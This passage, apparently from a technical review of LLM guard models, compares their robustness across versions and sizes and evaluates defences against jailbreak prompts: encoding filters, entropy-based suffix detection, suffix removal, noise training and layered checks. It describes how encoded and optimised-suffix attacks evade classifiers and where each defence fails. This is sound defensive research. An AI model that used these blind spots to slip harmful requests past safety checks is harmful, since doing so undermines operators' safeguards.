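The newer base model did slightly worse than the older one when trained on WildGuard's data, and all six scores were between 84.2% and 85.5%. The newer base model is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for Llama Guard 2's higher score. Changes in the training examples and categories are more plausible causes. The test prompts come from the same project as WildGuard's training data. This overlap inflates the two higher scores in the table but affects both base models alike.

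Other experiments also suggest that training data matters. When Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the BeaverTails training set, its F1 score on the test set rose from 0.736 to 0.852, and its false positive rate rose from 5.9% to 10.1%. Most of the gain probably came from learning BeaverTails' standard for "unsafe", which is stricter than Meta's.

Oblakov and colleagues removed examples typed in the wrong keyboard layout from the training data of an early version of their model. Its miss rate on such text rose from 35.7% to 62.6%, although the model's size didn't change. In their later experiments, the shares of altered harmful and altered harmless requests that were flagged repeatedly rose or fell together. A newer version of a guard model trained on more altered text could therefore miss fewer harmful requests without being more accurate overall.

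Newer versions also brought image support. In Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision*, the model's recall is 62.3% on prompts and 91.6% on replies. Meta attributes the low recall on prompts to ambiguous ones, such as the question "how do I buy this" with a picture of several objects. This ambiguity is unrelated to unusual text, and Meta advises against using the model for text alone. The attack test of Llama Guard 3 Vision therefore can't show whether a text-only version of the same age would have been easier or harder to defeat.

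The available tests do not show that newer Llama Guard versions are generally more robust. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer altered Russian requests than Llama Guard 3 8B, but it produced more false positives and did worse on most of the other tests in the same study. There is stronger evidence that each version fits Meta's current policy better than the one before.

### Are larger models more robust?

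Differences in size within a family are a better guide than differences between families, because the models usually have more in common. Oblakov and colleagues themselves base their conclusions about size mainly on two families from Chinese developers, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. The table gives the error rates on the same Russian requests as before:

| Model | False positive rate, clean | Miss rate, clean | False positive rate, altered | Miss rate, altered |
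|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 9% | 4% | 18% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 3% | 12% | 5% | 31% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 3% | 10% | 3% | 21% |

The largest model in each family missed fewer altered requests than the smallest and had a lower false positive rate on them, so a different threshold cannot explain the advantage. This is the study's best evidence that larger models are more robust.

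It is less clear whether the alterations affect larger models less. Altering the requests raised the miss rate by seven points in both the smallest and the largest Qwen3Guard models, so the largest did better on altered text mostly because it was already better on clean text. For YuFeng-XGuard, the miss rate rose by 19 points in the small model and 11 in the large one.

In some other families, the smaller model scored higher. Oblakov and colleagues combined the results of 19 groups of tests into one score per model. SingGuard scored 0.755 with 2 billion parameters and 0.634 with 4 billion. The smaller ShieldGemma model scored 0.525 and the larger one 0.491. The combined score is a geometric mean, which falls sharply if a model does very badly in a single group, so poor results in one group could explain the larger models' lower scores.

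The space a model takes up also depends on how precisely its parameters are stored. Meta reduced the numerical precision of Llama Guard 3 8B's parameters, which made the model about 40% smaller. Its F1 score on English prompts rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.950. An operator who needs a smaller model may therefore lose less by compressing a large one than by choosing one with fewer parameters, at least on ordinary text. Meta did not report results on garbled text.

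### A comparison that would isolate size

To measure the effect of size, researchers would fine-tune general-purpose models of several sizes from one family with the same tokenizer. They would use the same labelled examples, hazard categories and template for every model, and leave out images. The template matters because, in Young's tests, changing it affected some models' accuracy far more than others'.

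Several training runs per size would show how much the results vary by chance. Oblakov and colleagues trained their model three times with the same recipe, and the standard deviation of its F1 score on altered requests was about 0.011. A gap of 0.01 between two sizes would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference if each size were trained only once.

The researchers would then set a separate threshold for each model so that all flag the same share of clean harmless prompts, for example 2%. Using these thresholds, they would measure misses on clean and altered copies of the same harmful requests, and false positives on altered copies of the harmless prompts. Suppose a small model misses 10% of the clean harmful requests and 30% of the altered ones, while a large model misses 5% and 25%. The large model is better on both, but altering the text raises each model's miss rate by 20 percentage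 points.

Optimised suffixes would need a separate test. Reusing suffixes found for one model would mainly measure whether they transfer to others, and Leong's results suggest that most do not. The researchers would have to run a new search against each model with the same computing budget, and add random strings of the same length as a control. If the larger models still had fewer misses without more false positives, size would be the most likely reason.

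## Combining guard models with checks for unusual text

A perplexity filter and a guard model measure different things, so an operator who runs both should keep the two results separate. A system might instead add the guard model's harm score to the filter's unusualness score, each between 0 and 1. A pasted error log might score 0.1 for harm and 0.9 for unusualness, while a plainly worded request for help with a burglary might score 0.9 for harm and 0.1 for unusualness. Both totals are 1.0, even though the system should respond to the error log and refuse the burglary request.

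### Three responses to an unusual prompt

An operator can block an unusual prompt, normalise it and check it again, or send it to a stronger classifier or a person. Blocking requires no further checks, and it stops even attacks that no guard model can interpret. But it also stops every harmless prompt that the check flags, and these outnumber the attacks when attacks are rare.

Normalising turns the prompt into more ordinary text, for example by decoding it or deleting a suspicious passage, and the guard model then classifies the result. Harmless prompts can still get an answer this way. But the method works only if the software can recover the request, and it may damage text that was fine. The chat model must also receive the normalised version, because otherwise it would answer text that the guard model hasn't checked.

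Escalation leaves the prompt intact but takes more computation for each escalated prompt. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a small encoder with 147 million parameters sends uncertain cases to a guard model with 8 billion. Escalating 62% of prompts instead of 43% raised the F1 score on one benchmark from 77.4% to 81.1%. However, a guard model can misclassify garbled text with high confidence, and escalation based on uncertainty would miss those cases. A check for unusual text could trigger escalation for them, provided that the stronger classifier can interpret the text.

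The best response also depends on why the text is unusual. Software can decode text in a known encoding or delete a suspicious suffix, but it can do little with random letters.

### Counting characters per token

Tokenizers have single tokens for common strings, so ordinary English has several characters per token. Encoding text breaks up these strings, so the tokenizer has to use shorter tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this difference to filter prompts. The filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is too low.

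For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. Shifting every letter three places along the alphabet leaves the length unchanged but produces 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter's threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so it passes the original and flags the encoded version. The filter needs no language model, since the chat model's software has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

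Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, tested about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded copies of each. The copies used shifted letters, reversed text, digits in place of letters, binary code and Base64, a common way to write data as plain characters. Accuracy was above 99% for every encoding, with four tokenizers and thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals.

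For each tokenizer, the filter's accuracy was the same on four of the five encodings, which suggests that nearly all the errors came from the original prompts that these tests share. If each test had equal numbers of original and encoded prompts, the filter wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 1.2% of the originals. The researchers seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing, so the false positive rate could be higher on other text, especially code or long identification numbers.

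Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the filter can mistake them for encoded English. To prevent this, Zychlinski and Kainan also run the text through the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which often splits one Chinese character into several tokens. Decoding those tokens one at a time produces more characters than the original text has, whereas English letters produce the same number. An operator can use this difference to exempt Chinese and Arabic text, but the filter still does not cover encoded Chinese.

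When a prompt mixes ordinary and encoded text, the filter can slide a five-token window along it. The accuracy figures cover only fully encoded prompts, and using a window probably raises the false positive rate, as it can with perplexity checks.

The filter covers encodings that break words into short pieces, but not fluent attacks, and it would probably miss many GCG suffixes, which can contain long tokens in an improbable order. Zychlinski and Kainan tested it on fixed encodings, not against an attacker who knew about it. A flag also doesn't show that text is harmful, since programmers paste Base64 into chat models for ordinary reasons. It would be better to decode flagged text and run the guard model on the result than to block it.

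### Following entropy along a prompt

Newer optimised suffixes can be fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting change within the prompt instead of a high average.

They measure the entropy of the model's prediction at each position:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p is the probability of that token coming next. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one of the four has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, while surprisal measures how improbable the chosen token was. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that high entropy gives an attacker more plausible tokens to choose from without making the text less fluent.

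The detector works in three steps:

1. It measures the entropies in the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the chat model, and uses their median and typical spread as a baseline.
2. It converts each entropy in the user's prompt into a standardised value Z, the distance from the median divided by the spread.
3. It keeps a running total, W = max(0, previous W + Z), and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

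Here is an invented example with a threshold of 4, in which a suffix starts at token 4:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| W | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

The alarm comes at token 7. No single value of Z is extreme, but the total keeps growing because the values stay positive. The detector estimates that the suffix begins just after the last zero, at token 3, which is one token too early.

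The test used 1,012 attacks from five methods, including GCG and several that aim for fluent text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of three fluent methods. Perplexity over the whole prompt was therefore useless, with an area under the curve of true against false positives between 0.46 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The table compares the entropy detector with the best windowed perplexity filter for each model:

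| Chat model | F1, windowed perplexity | F1, entropy | Area, windowed perplexity | Area, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of 0.67, so the scores are less impressive than they look. A running total of surprisal on Llama 2 7B had an F1 score of 0.87, higher than the 0.82 for entropy, so the improvement does not come from entropy itself. Perplexity filters use the same surprisals, so their main weakness in this test was how they combined those values.

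False positives are the detector's biggest problem. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, it caught 84% of attacks but also flagged 29% of harmless prompts with similar perplexities. With new thresholds and harmless prompts of two or three times the perplexity, it flagged 20% and 18% of them, respectively. The windowed perplexity filter did worse, with a false positive rate that rose from 37% to 99%. At these rates, using either check to block prompts would mean refusing a large share of ordinary traffic.

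The detector also lost its advantage on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers left one attack method out when setting the threshold and then tested on that method, the detector's average F1 score was between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the windowed filter's. The drop was partly because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. Some of the GCG suffixes in the study targeted Llama Guard as well as the chat model, but none targeted the entropy detector. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers might design suffixes that change the entropy less.

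They also used the detector as a gate, running Llama Guard only on prompts that the detector flagged. On 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, this cut calls to the original Llama Guard by 42%. Recall fell from 0.85 to 0.82, and precision rose from 0.77 to 0.81. A gate cannot catch an attack that Llama Guard misses, even if the detector flags its suffix, because the system blocks a prompt only when both flag it.

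All the attacks in that test had suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that harmful requests without a suffix have similar entropies to harmless ones, so a gate would probably let many of them skip the guard model. An operator who wants to detect more attacks should run the guard model on every prompt and do further checks when the entropy alarm is triggered.

### Removing a suspected suffix

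*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) describes software that can delete suspicious text from a prompt instead of blocking the whole prompt. The software splits the prompt into segments of about one sentence, and a small encoder, BERT, labels each segment as part of an adversarial suffix or not. The software then corrects some likely errors. For example, it restores a flagged segment if the segments on both sides look normal, because a real suffix rarely appears in the middle of ordinary text. It either deletes what is still flagged or raises a warning, which an operator can use to escalate the prompt.

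The researchers collected 419,429 optimised suffixes, attached them to harmless instructions and used about 70% of them to train BERT. They then measured how often attacks made a chat model answer harmful requests. Each attack had up to 20 suffixes and counted as successful if any of them worked. The two rows for Llama 2 use different versions of the program that generated the suffixes:

| Chat model | Attack success without removal | With removal |
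|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, older suffix generator | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, newer suffix generator | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's summary gives a success rate below 4%, but that figure does not hold for GPT-3.5. The software removed the whole suffix in 76.4% of cases. In one failure, two ordinary words from the suffix remained, and GPT-3.5 still answered the request. In 2.9% of cases, the software deleted the entire prompt.

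Khachaturov and Mullins tested chat models, not guard models, but the same step could come before a guard model. Chi and colleagues' optimised suffixes raised Llama Guard 3 Vision's miss rate on prompts from 4% to 72%. If the software fully restored 76.4% of such prompts and did not help with the rest, the miss rate would fall to about 20%. The real figure could be quite different, because suffixes that target a guard model may not resemble those in BERT's training data.

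The study reports how the software changed scores on ordinary tasks, but not a false positive rate for harmless prompts. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.8% to a loss of 5.1%. The largest losses were on two tests of sentence completion, perhaps because unfinished sentences look like suffixes. An operator could limit these losses by running the guard model on both versions of the prompt and using the shortened one only if the guard model flags the original.

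The software removes suffixes from prompts, and Khachaturov and Mullins say it may miss attacks written by hand. They tested it on 50 requests with two attacks designed to get past perplexity filters. On GPT-3.5, removal lowered the success rate of one attack from 80% to 18% and the other from 78% to 16%. Nobody had adapted these attacks to the removal software, so the results do not show how it would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

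### Training on noisy examples

Developers can also make the guard model itself better at handling unusual text. In *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023) preferred this to paraphrasing every prompt with another language model, which can double the cost and delay the reply. They fine-tuned a small encoder on labelled conversations and on copies with random words or punctuation added at the end, because random noise takes much less computation to produce than optimised suffixes.

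When the encoder was trained without noisy examples, adding ten random words to each test text lowered its average F1 score over seven datasets from 77.1% to 52.6%. An encoder trained on similar noise scored 75.2% on clean texts and 74.2% on noisy ones. Training on noise therefore seems to prevent almost all of the drop, though it lowers the score on clean text by about two points.

The averages hide a less favourable result. One of the seven datasets, AdvBench, contains only harmful requests, so its F1 scores reveal the share that each encoder caught:

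| Training data | Clean requests caught | Requests with random words caught |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 86% | 64% |
| With random words | 70% | 63% |

After training on noise, the encoder caught no more of the noisy versions of these requests and fewer of the clean ones. The large gain in the average comes from other datasets, where fewer false positives on noisy harmless text could explain part of the gain. Kim and colleagues did not report false positives separately.

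The noisy examples did help against GCG suffixes. Without a classifier, the chat model Vicuna answered 90.8% of requests with these suffixes. The encoder trained without noise lowered this to 67.0%, and one trained with 20 random words and punctuation marks as noise lowered it to 40.0%. With the second encoder, attacks on two other chat models succeeded 28.0% and 24.8% of the time. The suffixes targeted the chat models, so this was not an adaptive attack on the encoder.

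Later work has used more kinds of noise. Oblakov and colleagues trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro on 38,729 altered texts, using eight kinds of alteration. They altered both harmful and harmless examples, which makes the model less likely to flag text just because it is noisy. Their robustness test uses five of the same eight kinds, so good results on it are weak evidence of how the model handles new kinds of noise.

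Another experiment suggests that such training carries over only partly. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) used damaged characters to train an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. With 10% of the characters damaged, the trained model retained 59% of its performance, up from 52%. The training helped only with damaged characters, not with changes to whole words.

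The gains can be larger within one kind of noise. *Latent Undertow* (2026) studied a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. Typing errors and other small changes near the end of a text lowered the probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points at a 1% false positive rate. Training the probe on random combinations of such changes raised its detection rate from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the loss.

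### Predicting when the verdict is wrong

Checks for unusual text cannot find a guard model's mistakes on fluent prompts. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) instead train a second model to predict whether the guard model's verdict is correct. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, did this because privacy rules often prevent staff from reading customers' prompts and counting the guard model's errors directly. The second model receives the prompt and the verdict, but not the guard model's weights or verdict score.

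They used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary instructions. Each time, they left one dataset out of the training data and tested on it. Trusting every verdict gives the guard model's own accuracy, so a useful predictor has to do better. The table shows average accuracy on the unseen datasets for the three main approaches. GPT-5.4 received ten labelled examples, and its column gives the best of three versions:

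| Guard model | Trusting every verdict | GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned Phi-4 14B | Small network using embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 76.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 76.2% | 70.3% |

GPT-5.4 improved accuracy by 25.8 points for Granite Guardian, 11.2 for Qwen3Guard and 13.6 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the benefit generally falls as the guard model gets more accurate. But they compared only three guard models, and two were almost equally accurate, so the trend depends mainly on Granite Guardian. The gains also varied between datasets. The best version for Granite Guardian improved accuracy on 11 of the 13 datasets, while the best version for Qwen3Guard improved it on only six.

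A simpler explanation for GPT-5.4's results is that it is probably a better classifier than the guard models. A verdict is correct exactly when it matches the prompt's label, so a model that can classify the prompt can also judge the verdict. This would explain why GPT-5.4's accuracy was between 79% and 84% for all three guard models, and why the weakest one gained most. Having GPT-5.4 classify the prompts directly would test this, but the study does not include that comparison.

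The predictions are more useful for ranking verdicts than for estimating how many are wrong. Even the best of the models that give a probability had an expected calibration error of about 21 points. An operator could still accept the verdicts with the highest scores and send the rest to a stronger classifier. But to keep errors among the accepted verdicts at 10% or less, the best rankings accepted only 24% to 36% of verdicts, so most of the traffic would go to the stronger classifier. The datasets are difficult, with guard models wrong about a third of the time or more, so ordinary traffic might need less escalation.

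The predictor also raises false alarms. When the best GPT-5.4 versions called a verdict wrong, they were right between 57% and 75% of the time. The method covers both fluent and garbled prompts, but the researchers did not test attacks designed to fool both the guard model and the predictor.

### What combined checks cost and gain

If a system blocks a prompt when any check flags it, false positives accumulate. Suppose a guard model wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts and an independent check wrongly flags 1%. A harmless prompt passes both with a probability of 0.97 × 0.99, so the joint false positive rate is

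1 − 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.0397, or about 4%

Adding another independent check with a false positive rate of 0.8%, in the range estimated for the characters-per-token filter, would raise the combined rate to 4.7%. Adding one with a rate of 18%, the lowest for the entropy detector, would raise it to 21%. A check with many false positives should therefore trigger further checks rather than block prompts.

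Real checks are rarely independent. A pasted error log may trigger both a perplexity filter and a guard model that has learned to distrust odd text. If the checks have error rates a and b, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with a probability of

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The formula applies both to false positives and to misses. The table uses the same false positive rates and assumes that the guard model misses 20% of attacks and the other check misses 40%:

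| Overlap between errors | Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 0% |
| Independent errors | 3.97% | 8% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 3.5% | 14% |
| As large as possible | 3.0% | 20% |

Correlation changes the false positive rate by at most one percentage point, but it determines whether the second check is worth having. In the last row, the second check catches nothing that the guard model misses.

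The share of attacks that gets past both checks depends on how many of them are fluent. Suppose half the attacks are fluent and half are garbled, and the guard model misses 10% of the fluent ones and 30% of the garbled ones. A perplexity filter misses all the fluent attacks and 5% of the garbled ones. If the misses are independent within each group, 10% of fluent attacks and 1.5% of garbled attacks pass both checks, or 5.75% overall. Without the filter, 20% would pass. If attackers switch to only fluent text, 10% pass with or without the filter, and the filter still flags some harmless inputs.

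Blocking a prompt only when both checks flag it reduces false positives but lets more attacks through. If the checks' errors were independent, the false positive rate in the table's example would fall to 0.03%, but 52% of attacks would pass. The entropy gate in front of Llama Guard uses this rule.

Researchers have long known that combining classifiers helps only if their errors differ, but *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that work on safeguards for language models combines classifiers without measuring whether their errors differ. One exception is *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which found that only 23% of the errors of two very different classifiers overlapped. Its system sends a prompt to a larger model only when a small classifier is unsure about it. In one test, the system sent fewer than 8% of prompts to the larger model and missed fewer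 than 4% of attacks.

Pairing two large language models may be less useful. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. A stronger model can still correct many of a guard model's mistakes, but adding a third model of the same kind may help little. A check that uses different information, such as characters per token, is more likely to catch attacks that these models miss, and so is a second classifier that disagrees with the guard model on optimised suffixes.

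Low overlap between the attacks that each check misses in a fixed set can also be falsely reassuring, because an attacker can search for inputs that every check misses. *False Floors* (2026) reports defences that looked sound when judged by the signal they used, but not when judged by the harm that got through the whole system. To measure the benefit of a combination, researchers would have to attack all its checks at once and count the harmful requests that the chat model answers.
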